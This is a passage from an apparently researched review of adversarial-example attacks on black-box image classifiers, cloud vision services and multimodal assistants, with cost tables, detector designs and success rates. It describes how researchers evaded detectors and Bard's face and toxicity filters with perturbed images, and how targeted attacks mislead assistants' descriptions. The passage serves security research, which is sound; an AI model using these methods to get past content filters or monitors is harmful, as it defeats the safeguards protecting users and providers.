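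One-shot attacks can work well. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017), Hosseini, Chen and colleagues trained a surrogate on 100 labelled digits without querying the target, then changed 10% of the pixels in other digits to produce a chosen wrong answer. Of the images that fooled the surrogate, 66% also made the target give that answer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), most untargeted examples made on public networks fooled the commercial service Clarifai, although the researchers did not know what model it used.

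The next table compares how many queries each kind of attack needs. The times and prices are based on Google Cloud Vision's 2019 limit of 1,800 queries a minute and its charge of $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public surrogate | 1 | under a second | under 1 cent |
| Surrogate trained on the target's labels (digits) | 800 to 6,400 | 27 seconds to 4 minutes | $1.20 to $9.60 |
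| Query-based, all scores (photographs) | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $17 |
| Query-based, top score only (photographs) | 49,624 | 28 minutes | $74 |
| Query-based, label only (photographs) | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $4,050 |

A surrogate for a service that labels photographs would probably take many more queries to train than one for digits. But the attacker makes those queries only once, whereas a query-based attack needs new ones for every image.

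### Labels without scores

The photograph figures are medians from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which tested targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.05. When the classifier returned only the top label, the attack needed more than 200 times as many queries, because the attacker had to estimate each missing score from many noisy copies of the image. However, the attack's success rate fell only from 99.2% to 90%.

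Hiding scores hinders some other attacks less. In label-only tests on CIFAR-10 reported in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), the method of Ilyas and colleagues needed 325,200 queries on average, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720.

Hiding scores does less to stop an attacker from training a surrogate. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) reported in *PRADA* that labels are enough to train an accurate copy, although adversarial examples transfer better when the attacker also has the probabilities. Rounding the scores is even less effective. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding lowered the accuracy of a copied CIFAR-10 model only from 80.8% to 80.3%, while returning just the highest scores lowered it to 69.6%. These figures measure how well the copy classifies images, but the 2016 attacks showed that a poor classifier can still be a good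 surrogate.

Published descriptions of what services return sometimes conflict. Ilyas and colleagues found that Google Cloud Vision gave scores for up to ten labels, but a year later Chen and colleagues described it as returning only a label.

### Rate limits

Google's 2019 query limit would barely have slowed training a surrogate like those of 2016. A limit of 100 queries a day would spread 800 queries over eight days, but it would make the service useless to a business with thousands of photographs to label. Rate limits also usually apply to each account, and Papernot and colleagues point out that colluding users can split the queries.

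Charging for queries discourages only the longest attacks. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a million-query attack would cost $2,400.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

A query-based attack sends many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary customers seldom do. Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks for this pattern. It is "stateful", meaning that it remembers earlier queries instead of judging each image alone. For every new image, the service does the following:

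1. It uses a small neural network, the similarity encoder, to summarise the image as 256 numbers. The encoder has learned to give similar numbers to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
2. It finds the 50 nearest summaries among those it has stored for the same user.
3. It computes the average distance to those 50.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack and can close the account. Otherwise it stores the new summary.

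In symbols, the service raises an alarm when

(1/50) Σᵢ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ < threshold

where E is the encoder, x the new image and xᵢ the 50 nearest earlier ones. Storing summaries instead of pictures saves space and reduces the risk to customers' privacy.

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections per adversarial example, and the method of Ilyas and colleagues triggered 6,377. Both average about one detection per 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a rule that needs 50 earlier queries. If the service closes the account each time, the attacker needs a new account for every detection. The most effective targeted attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own detector still triggered 97 detections.

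The detector is cheap to run. A customer who sent queries at Google's maximum rate for 100 hours would produce 5.5 gigabytes of summaries, which would cost the provider at most $0.14 a month to store. If the service kept each user's last 10,000 queries, Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to spend about $1,500 to make one adversarial image undetected, compared with $20 without the detector. Later work, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), found such detectors unreliable against attackers who adapt to them.

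False alarms are another problem. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million images daily. Some honest customers also send long runs of similar pictures, such as frames from a security camera. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging innocent queries.

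Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured this trade-off by hiding attack queries among photographs and camera frames. Blacklight is an earlier detector that compares small pieces of each image. These are averages over five attacks on an ImageNet model:

| Detector | Attack queries caught | Innocent queries flagged |
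|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 6% |

Their detector first looks for similar images and then checks how the model's scores change from one query to the next. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, but scores for camera frames should not. The provider can use this check even if it hides the scores from customers. The false-alarm rate averaged 6% and reached 9% for one attack, although the paper's abstract gives 6% as the highest rate. Many of the benign images were near-duplicates, so a typical service might see fewer false alarms.

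Chen and colleagues' detector needed about 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so a one-shot transfer attack would be over before it could respond. They acknowledge this limitation and therefore combined the detector with ensemble adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, this training cut the success rate of a transferred fast gradient attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. The trained network misclassified 14.6% of clean images, up from 7.8% without the training, so the attack apparently added almost no errors to those it already made. The test also used older attacks made on a single undefended surrogate.

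### Detecting the training of a surrogate

A service can detect the queries used to train a surrogate from the distances between them. In the 2016 method, the attacker makes each new image by taking a fixed step from an earlier one, which gives these distances an unusual pattern. PRADA, a detector built by Juuti and colleagues, raises an alarm when the distances stop following the bell curve expected of ordinary queries. It detected every earlier attack they tested, with no false alarms.

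PRADA did worse against newer methods of copying a model. *ES Attack* reports that PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images used to copy a digit classifier. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that PRADA's scores for honest customers and some attackers were hard to tell apart.

Mei and colleagues instead compare each account's recent images with the model's training data and send random labels to accounts that look suspicious. This assumes that honest customers' images resemble the training data more closely than a thief's do, so an honest customer with unusual images could get wrong answers. The researchers also note that an attacker with enough suitable data can train a comparable model without copying this one.

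### Altering the scores

A provider that wants to keep returning scores can make them misleading to anyone training a surrogate. Kilcher and Hofmann (2017), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, do this by applying the idea behind the fast gradient sign method to the answer instead of the image:

y* = y + ε · sign(∇ᵧ ‖∇_θ loss‖)

Here y is the list of scores, y* is the altered list, and ε limits the change to each score rather than to each pixel. The inner gradient, ∇_θ loss, is the adjustment that a training step would make to the model's parameters θ. The provider changes the scores in the direction that makes this adjustment as large as possible, so that when a surrogate is trained on them, its training steps are repeatedly too large. The provider cannot see the surrogate, so it computes the change on its own model, which the surrogate is meant to imitate.

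Changing the scores by as little as 0.003 was enough to disrupt the attack. On handwritten digits, the top label stayed the same in more than 99.9% of answers, so customers would hardly notice the change. Surrogates trained on the altered scores did little better than random guessing, and adversarial examples made with them had almost no effect on the target.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. Kilcher and Hofmann admit in a footnote that an attacker could discard the scores and train on the top labels, but they did not test this. They argue that training on labels alone can require a great many queries, yet the 2016 attacks did it with 800. Mei and colleagues conclude that altering scores while preserving the top label gives "almost no protection" against attackers who use only labels. The defence might still stop a careless attacker, but one who checked the surrogate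 on a few labelled images would see that something had gone wrong.

Randomly altering the images can also give the same query different answers. According to *PuriDefense*, this slows query-based attacks by making it harder for attackers to tell which of their changes helped. A purifier of the same type without the randomness left an ImageNet classifier with 5.1% accuracy under a strong query-based attack.

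### Refusing suspicious images

Refusal can stop even a one-shot attack, because it acts on the adversarial image itself. Hosseini and colleagues add an extra class, called NULL, for invalid inputs, and train the classifier to use it for images that someone has altered:

1. Train the classifier on clean images.
2. Measure what share of images an attacker could make it misclassify by changing a given number of pixels.
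3. Continue training on clean and adversarial images, using that share as the desired probability of NULL.

For example, if changing 5% of the pixels is enough to fool the classifier on 40% of images, an image altered by that amount should get a NULL probability of 0.4, with most of the rest going to the correct label. This gradual scale matters because ordinary images also differ a little from the training data, and a classifier that rejected every small difference would reject images from honest customers.

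No adversarial examples transferred to the defended digit classifier. On traffic signs, the transfer rate was close to zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and below 10% for attacks that changed every pixel slightly. The defence had little effect on clean accuracy, which rose from 99.35% to 99.46% on digits and fell from 97.77% to 97.37% on signs.

The tests were partly defence-aware. One attacker queried the defended classifier and trained the surrogate on its outputs, including the NULL class, but this helped the attack only slightly because the classifier returned NULL for most queries. Hosseini and colleagues do not report an attack from a surrogate trained with the full defence. That would be a much harder test, since other defences have failed far more often against surrogates trained with the same defence. The images were also small and greyscale, and the attacks were early methods.

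Refusing to label an image is safer than mislabelling it only if the customer has another way to label it. Hosseini and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement or asking a person to look at the image. These alternatives may suit medical diagnosis better than a service that labels millions of holiday photographs.

### Is transfer the attack that remains?

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that a provider should use every available service-level measure and then train its model against the attacks those measures cannot stop, which are mainly transfer attacks from public models. Their defence, PubDef, is based on this argument. They are right that most service-level measures do nothing against a single adversarial image made using a public model.

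Their argument also depends on the measures stopping the other attacks, for which the evidence is weaker. Hiding scores makes query-based attacks need more queries but does not prevent them, and adaptive attackers have evaded the detectors. Training a surrogate on the target's labels may take too few queries for a rate limit to matter, at least on simple tasks.

Sitawarin and colleagues say that their assumptions suit security tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where one failed attempt can expose the attacker. On a general image service, a failed adversarial image gets the correct label without exposing the attacker, who can then try another. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure would probably be lower, because real attempts on the same picture are not independent. However,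 ten similar images are too few to trigger a detector that looks for 50.

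## Commercial image recognition services

In the 2016 experiments, the researchers supplied the training data for the models they attacked. The providers of Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and the Baidu and Alibaba image services train the models on their own data, and an attacker knows neither the training images nor the full list of labels. None of the studies below identifies a documented defence against adversarial examples in these services, so the researchers had to infer what protection there was from how the services responded to noise, filters and transferred images.

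### Random noise and simple filters

*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* describes tests on Google's demonstration website on 7 April 2017. The researchers added impulse noise, which makes randomly chosen pixel values fully dark or fully bright. They increased the amount in steps of 5% until every label the service returned was unrelated to the picture. For 100 photographs from ImageNet, this took noise in an average of 14.25% of pixel values, and 35% was always enough. In portraits, the service stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8%.

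The random-noise attack was not a transfer attack, because it required no surrogate model and was not designed to exploit weaknesses that models share. It could also change a pixel value by almost the full range, far more than a budget of 16/255 allows.

The researchers then ran the noisy pictures through a noise filter before uploading them. For one photograph of a gazelle, the service's top labels were originally "mammal" (92%) and "gazelle" (91%). With 10% noise they became "ecosystem" and "leaf", and filtering restored the original labels and scores. The researchers report that the service gave mostly the original labels for all their filtered images, but they give no recovery rate.

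The recovery is further evidence that Google was not filtering out this kind of noise effectively, because a second filter would have made little difference if it had been. The service may still have resized or compressed images, since neither step is designed to remove impulse noise.

The test was also easy for the filter, because the researchers chose one that suited the noise and did not add more noise in response. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, ran a harder one. They studied services that flag pornography, violence or politicians in pictures, and kept adding impulse noise until the service stopped flagging the image. These are the success rates against the pornography detectors, with and without a median filter in front:

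| Service | No filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 100% | 7% |
| Amazon | 100% | 8% |
| Baidu | 100% | 90% |
| Google | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 100% |

The filter worked very well for two services and hardly at all for the other three. A different filter, a Gaussian blur, did not stop the attack on Google, Baidu and Azure, but it forced the attacker to add almost twice as much noise to the image as before. Li and colleagues also found that filters made the detectors somewhat less accurate, and they doubt that one filter could handle every kind of attack.

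### Signs of preprocessing at Amazon

Goodman and Wei (2019) ran a similar test in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*. They altered 100 photographs of cats with noise, rotation and the removal of colours. Noise changed the top label almost every time at Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, but only about half the time at Amazon. Goodman and Wei, who worked at Baidu, speculate that Amazon had put a lot of work into preprocessing.

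Amazon's protection could have come from training the model on noisy pictures rather than from a filter. It was also narrow. Goodman and Wei fooled all the services more than 98% of the time by blending each cat with another picture, although the cat made up only a small part of the most successful blends.

The comparison between services is less clear than it looks, because Microsoft's service recognised only 58 of the 100 unaltered cats. Goodman and Wei used noise in only 1% to 4% of pixel values, far less than the 2017 tests on Google needed, but their definition of success was looser. They counted any top label other than "cat" as a success, whereas the earlier test required every label to be unrelated to the picture.

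### Transfer attacks on four services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran the largest study of transfer attacks on these services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They tested object recognition on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, and the classification of faces as male or female on all but Google, which does not offer it.

For each task, the researchers perturbed 200 images in 180 ways, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples. They combined nine attack methods with surrogate models that differed in architecture, depth and training. The perturbation budget was 0.1 (about 25/255), larger than the usual 16/255. It left faint but noticeable noise, so the researchers describe the experiment as a stress test.

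Deciding whether an attack had succeeded was difficult. A service may return "sports", "sphere" and "baseball" for a picture of a baseball, with the most specific label last. Mao and colleagues handled this in three steps:

1. They sent the service the original images and selected by hand the returned labels that fitted each of their ten classes.
2. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which they set at 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba. The last two services give many of their labels low scores.
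3. They counted an adversarial example as misclassified if none of the fitting labels remained.

They also recorded how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. The table gives the average rates for both tasks:

| Service | Object misclassified | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Female face misclassified | Male face misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
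| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

These averages cover all the settings that used ResNet surrogates, both weak and strong, so they are what an attacker could expect from choosing one of those settings at random. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these averages, because the test used few classes, hand-made lists of labels and different thresholds. The order also changes from column to column. Alibaba had the lowest rate of misclassified objects but returned the surrogate's wrong label more than three times as often as Baidu.

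The researchers take the second column as evidence that targeted attacks can succeed on real services, which earlier work had found almost impossible. But the wrong label was whatever the surrogate output, not one an attacker had picked in advance, and the service could return the correct label alongside it.

### Weak attacks, strong attacks and random noise

The choice of attack made a large difference. The averages below cover all four services and come from adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression, a statistical model that separates the effects of the service, the attack and the surrogate:

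| Attack | Objects misclassified |
|---|---|
| One step towards the label the surrogate finds least likely | 22% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 21% |
| PGD | 14% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 9% |
| DeepFool | 9% |

The last two attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, so their examples barely cross the surrogate's border between classes and rarely transfer. The rates include pictures the services would have misclassified without any perturbation, which probably account for some of that 9%.

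The choice of service accounted for about 65% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the attack method for another 24%. The training and depth of the ResNet surrogates had little effect. In a separate group of VGG surrogates, though, the 16-layer model produced a misclassification rate about eight percentage points higher than the shallower and deeper versions did.

Mao and colleagues report their results mainly as regression coefficients, so the best settings have to be estimated from those. The most effective combination in the VGG regression was the 16-layer surrogate with the fast gradient sign method. The next table compares its estimated rates with the averages above and with a test of random noise at the same budget:

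| Service | Average over all settings | Random noise | Best VGG setting (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% | 45% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% | 42% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% | 30% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% | 29% |

The estimates are rough, because the regression assumes that a better attack adds the same number of percentage points on every service.

The noise randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1. The researchers drew up to 1,000 such patterns for each image, stopping when one fooled the surrogate, and did not use the surrogate's gradient. The noise beat the average transfer attack on all four services and came close to the best estimate on three. Random changes mostly cancel out in a linear model, so the result suggests that many of the errors at this budget came from general damage to the image rather than from weaknesses that the models share.

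Mao and colleagues report a related finding, that the misclassification rate correlates more strongly with a perturbation's overall size (more than 0.8) than with its maximum change per pixel (at most 0.41). Two perturbations with the same maximum change can differ greatly in overall size, depending on how many pixels they change by the full amount.

The researchers advise providers on how to test their services but do not recommend a defence. They suggest trying the fast gradient sign method first, using perturbations that are large overall and that fool the surrogate with high confidence, and keeping a set of pictures that are hard to classify, because pictures the surrogate already got wrong made better starting points for an attack. They also urge the services to take transfer attacks more seriously, since even an inexperienced attacker could expect some success at little cost.

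### A stronger attack on Google

A low average is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced the distribution relevant attack in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. The attack also did best against an adversarially trained network in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested it on Google Cloud Vision with 500 images that the service had originally labelled correctly, generating all the adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 surrogate with a standard perturbation budget of 16/255.

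| Attack | Correct label missing | Chosen wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.6% | 8.2% |
| Simple, an earlier targeted attack | 51.8% | 19.4% |
| Distribution relevant attack | 86.6% | 48.6% |

The new attack's lead over 500 images is far too large to be due to chance. The targeted result also suggests transfer, not just general damage to the image. Nearly half of these targeted attacks succeeded despite whatever preprocessing or training Google used at the time.

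PGD's 50.6% is also more than twice the average that Mao and colleagues found for Google, even though Zhu and colleagues used a smaller budget. The two teams used different pictures and rules for matching labels, and Google may have changed the model between the tests. Any of these could explain the gap.

### Accidental obstacles

Several ordinary features of a commercial service make transfer harder, even if the provider never intended them as defences.

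One difference between the surrogates and the commercial services is their training data. The surrogates in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* were trained to distinguish ten classes, and some were trained on only a few thousand pictures. Amazon says that its service continues to learn from new data and that it has access to billions of images a day. A model trained on different data may rely on different features, which would make its gradients less aligned with the surrogate's.

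Returning a long list of labels also improves a service's measured robustness. The service in the gazelle example returned eight labels for the original picture, including "wildlife", "antelope" and "impala". If any fitting label counts as correct, an attacker has to remove all the fitting labels. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that accepting broad labels such as "sports" for a baseball lowers the measured misclassification rate.

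Some services use more than a single classifier. According to Li and colleagues, a cloud-based detector may first find and outline the objects in a picture, and a person may decide complicated cases. Alibaba, for example, offered human review of suspicious images. If one module crops or rescales the picture for the next, a perturbation made for the whole picture may no longer line up with the next module's input. Li and colleagues say that adversarial examples transfer poorly to such systems, but they did not measure transfer, since their own attacks used noise and repeated queries.

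They also suggest that the providers may already have been hiding precise scores as a defence. Amazon and Alibaba returned rough scores, and Google's detector used words such as "LIKELY". The providers could equally have done this for customers' convenience. The rough scores and labels did not stop their query-based attacks, one of which got 78% of pornographic images past Google's detector with at most 1,080 queries for each successful image.

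Resizing and compression are further obstacles. Li and colleagues found that saving an image as a JPEG weakened their attacks somewhat, so they used PNG files, which preserve every pixel value. In the conference talk *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, Xin (2020) gave unknown resizing, cropping and blurring as a reason cloud services are harder to attack. Xin worked on security at Baidu but was describing other companies' services as an outsider.

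The talk also showed that these obstacles may give little protection. Adversarial examples made on a group of public networks fooled Amazon, Google and Clarifai less than half the time, which Xin attributed to preprocessing. A second attack used a single public network, retrained only to detect cats, and changed the network's internal signals as well as its answer. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the services presumably processed its images in the same way. The test used 100 pictures of cats, so the rates are imprecise, but the difference is too large to be chance.

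Xin recommends adversarial training, robustness tests and detectors to developers, but doesn't say whether Baidu's image service used any of them. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* gives little evidence about whether the four services used adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates work better against robust models and much worse against ordinary ones. In the tests on commercial services, adversarially trained surrogates raised the misclassification rate for objects by one percentage point and lowered the rates for faces by about two. Both changes are too small to suggest what kind of model the providers were running.

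### Face recognition and who moves last

A provider can replace its model at any time, which matters most when the perturbed images cannot be changed, as in face recognition. People can use Fawkes or LowKey to perturb their photographs slightly before posting them online. If a company collects those photographs to build a face recogniser, the recogniser should learn misleading features and later fail to identify the same people in ordinary pictures. This is data poisoning, an attack on a model's training data, but it depends on transfer because the tools use surrogate models to make the perturbations.

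Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that the company has a decisive advantage because it moves last. Once the company has copied a photograph, the owner can no longer change the perturbation. The company can then wait for a better model or train one to resist the tool that made the perturbation.

The researchers tested both strategies on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, using local models. In each of 20 runs, a different celebrity perturbed every photograph they posted. An ordinary recogniser misidentified these people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. They then used the tools to perturb photographs of half the celebrities and trained the recogniser to treat the clean and perturbed versions alike. After this training, the tools gave no protection. A separate detector recognised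 perturbed photographs with 99.8% precision.

Waiting for newer recognisers also defeated the perturbations. The updated version of Fawkes, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on the model it used as a surrogate, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP. People could not regain their privacy by switching tools either. When half of a person's photographs had the old Fawkes perturbation and half had the new one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the model that the new version targeted.

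These tests favoured the users in two ways. All the photographs were already cropped and aligned, so the perturbations did not have to survive unknown preprocessing. The researchers also assumed that each person had perturbed every photograph online, although a single unperturbed one greatly weakened the protection. However, they acknowledge that using a curated set of photographs and protecting only one person at a time may have made the company's task easier.

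By contrast, someone who sends a new adversarial image to a hosted service can adapt it to the defence the provider has already chosen. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make this distinction and say that attacks with new images favour the attacker. An updated model should therefore help a provider that rechecks old uploads, but it offers no lasting protection against new adversarial images.

The same study shows why old adversarial examples make a poor test of a new service. The researchers used PGD to attack a group of leading image networks from 2015, including Inception-v3. The resulting examples transferred well to other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. The later networks did not need to be designed as defences to resist them.

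### Baidu's service in 2025

An old surrogate can still be useful with a better attack. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Inception-v3 to attack Baidu's general image recognition service, which can distinguish more than 100,000 categories. They looked for perturbations that keep working when the image changes slightly, on the theory that these depend less on the surrogate's quirks. Some of the resulting images fooled the service, although people could easily recognise what they showed.

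The researchers measured success both by whether the top label was wrong and by whether all of the top five were. Their attack beat the older ones by at least five percentage points on both measures. But they tested only 60 images, so five points is a difference of three images, which could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues used the same attack and surrogate, with many more images, on local models whose defences they knew. The attack succeeded 87.6% of the time against JPEG compression and 43.1% of the time against the denoiser that won the 2017 competition. They could not switch the preprocessing on and off in Baidu's service, so they could not tell from their test whether the service had either kind of defence.

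## Image attacks on multimodal assistants

Bard, Google's chatbot in 2023, is a clearer case than Baidu's service because users could see two of its safeguards. It refused to discuss pictures of people and rejected violent or pornographic pictures. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked both safeguards and also tried to make Bard misdescribe ordinary photographs. They identified the safeguards from replies such as "Sorry, I can't help with images of people yet", so Bard may have had others they did not notice.

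### Why public encoders make good surrogates

Open assistants such as LLaVA process a picture in three steps:

answer = language model(connector(vision encoder(image)), question)

The connector converts the encoder's embedding into a form the language model can use. If commercial assistants work in a similar way, the language model gets all its information about the image from the encoder, so an attacker who shifts the embedding can cause a wrong answer without attacking the language model.

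CLIP and other public encoders do the same job and learned from similar pictures, so they probably share many non-robust features with the encoder inside a commercial assistant. An attacker can use them as surrogates in two ways, keeping the change to each pixel within the budget ε:

- An untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from the original by maximising Σᵢ ‖Eᵢ(x*) − Eᵢ(x)‖². Here x is the original picture, x* the altered one and Eᵢ the i-th surrogate encoder.
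- A targeted attack pulls the embedding towards that of another picture, t, by maximising the average of cos(Eᵢ(x*), Eᵢ(t)). If it works, the assistant describes t while a person still sees x.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that the perturbation must then shift the embedding in the assistant's own encoder, and that this shift must persist through the connector and language model and change the answer.

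### Bard's descriptions of ordinary photographs

Dong and colleagues used the untargeted version, with three public encoders as surrogates and a budget of 16/255. They altered 100 photographs from the 2017 competition and asked Bard to describe them. An attack succeeded only if Bard got the main object wrong, so mistakes about colours, numbers or the background did not count. They later sent the same images to three other assistants.

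| Assistant | Altered: main object wrong | Altered: refused | Unaltered: main object wrong | Unaltered: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

In one case Bard described a stone castle as two men. The images that fooled it still worked when the researchers reworded the request.

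Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four assistants. Its lead over GPT-4V and ERNIE Bot is clear, but the gap between its 22 errors in 100 and Bing Chat's 26 could easily be chance. That gap also depends on how refusals are counted. Among the altered images that each assistant agreed to describe, Bard misread 23% and Bing Chat 37%.

A second attack used three whole open assistants, instead of encoders, to look for a perturbation that would make them produce a chosen false sentence. It misled Bard only 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that attacks on encoders may transfer better because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do.

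*How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (2023) reports an earlier, much smaller test in which Bard misread all four sets of adversarial examples it received. Four sets are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Content filters and perturbations

Bard's two safeguards, a face filter and a toxicity filter, looked for forbidden content. A defence against perturbations is meant to keep the answer correct when someone has altered the picture, or to detect the alteration. An altered photograph of a castle contains nothing forbidden, so both filters would let it through even if they worked perfectly. The 22% success rate therefore does not show that either filter failed.

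Content filters are also classifiers, so attackers can target them with adversarial examples. To attack the face filter, Dong and colleagues perturbed pictures of people until three public face detectors became less confident that the pictures contained a face. For the toxicity filter, they reused the earlier attack on public encoders, because some public toxicity detectors are simple classifiers built on encoders such as CLIP. An attack on the face filter succeeded if Bard accepted and described the picture. Each row of the table covers 100 images.

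| Filter | Images | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Portraits, 1024 × 1024 pixels | 4% | 7% |
| Faces | Celebrity photographs, 250 × 250 pixels | 8% | 38% |
| Toxicity | Violent, bloody or pornographic pictures | 36% | not reported |

Dong and colleagues conclude that attackers can easily evade both filters. That is reasonable for toxicity, where more than a third of the pictures got through, but too strong for faces, where the filter stopped at least 92% of the pictures at the standard budget. They also give no figures for unaltered pictures, so some of the 4% and 8% that got past the face filter may be faces it would have missed anyway.

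Bard correctly described some of the pictures that got past the toxicity filter. In these cases the perturbation had changed the filter's decision but not the description, which suggests that the filter was a separate model. A provider that adds such a filter has to make it robust too.

In these tests, Bing Chat came closest to having a defence against perturbations. It rejected 30% of the altered images as noisy, compared with 1% of the unaltered ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether these rejections came from a noise detector Microsoft had built or from the assistant itself. GPT-4V tended to describe such images vaguely instead of refusing them.

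### M-Attack and M-Attack-V2

Attacks on assistants improved quickly after 2023. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025) introduced M-Attack, a targeted attack that matches parts of the altered picture to the target picture, so that the perturbation carries recognisable detail. On 100 images with a budget of 16/255, it succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and 94% on o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. It succeeded less often on Gemini 2.0 (78%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (37%).

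M-Attack-V2, whose results against JPEG compression and DiffPure appeared earlier, steadies the search by averaging over many parts of the picture at each step. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks on newer assistants, again at 16/255, using 100 pairs of original and target pictures. They then repeated most of the tests on 1,000 pairs.

| Assistant | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
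|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

Success rates on the larger test are more reliable and mostly lower, but the newer attack still has the highest rate on every assistant. The smaller test is noisy. In two experiments with apparently identical settings, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 76% and 58% of the time on GPT-6 Luna, and 60% and 68% on GPT-6 Astra.

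Attacks with smaller perturbations succeed much less often on some assistants. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 98% on Grok 4.7, but at 4/255 the rates fell to 13% and 57%. People can sometimes see the larger perturbations. When Zhao and colleagues asked volunteers to pick out altered pictures, they identified 42% of those at 16/255 and 27% of those at 8/255, while wrongly flagging 2% and 7% of the clean ones, respectively.

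The attack works on chest X-rays as well as everyday photographs. Against Claude 3.7, it succeeded 83% of the time on the X-rays and 67% of the time on the competition's photographs.

### What counts as a success

Both teams used a language model as the judge. The assistant describes the altered picture and the target picture, and the judge scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counts as a success. According to the judge's instructions, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar, so this is a lenient test. Li and colleagues show how much the threshold matters by applying several to M-Attack's results on 1,000 images:

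| Similarity must reach | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

A stricter measure compares the model's description with keywords that people chose for the target picture. With M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra's description matched at least half of the keywords for 50% of images and all of them for 20%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 88% and 48%.

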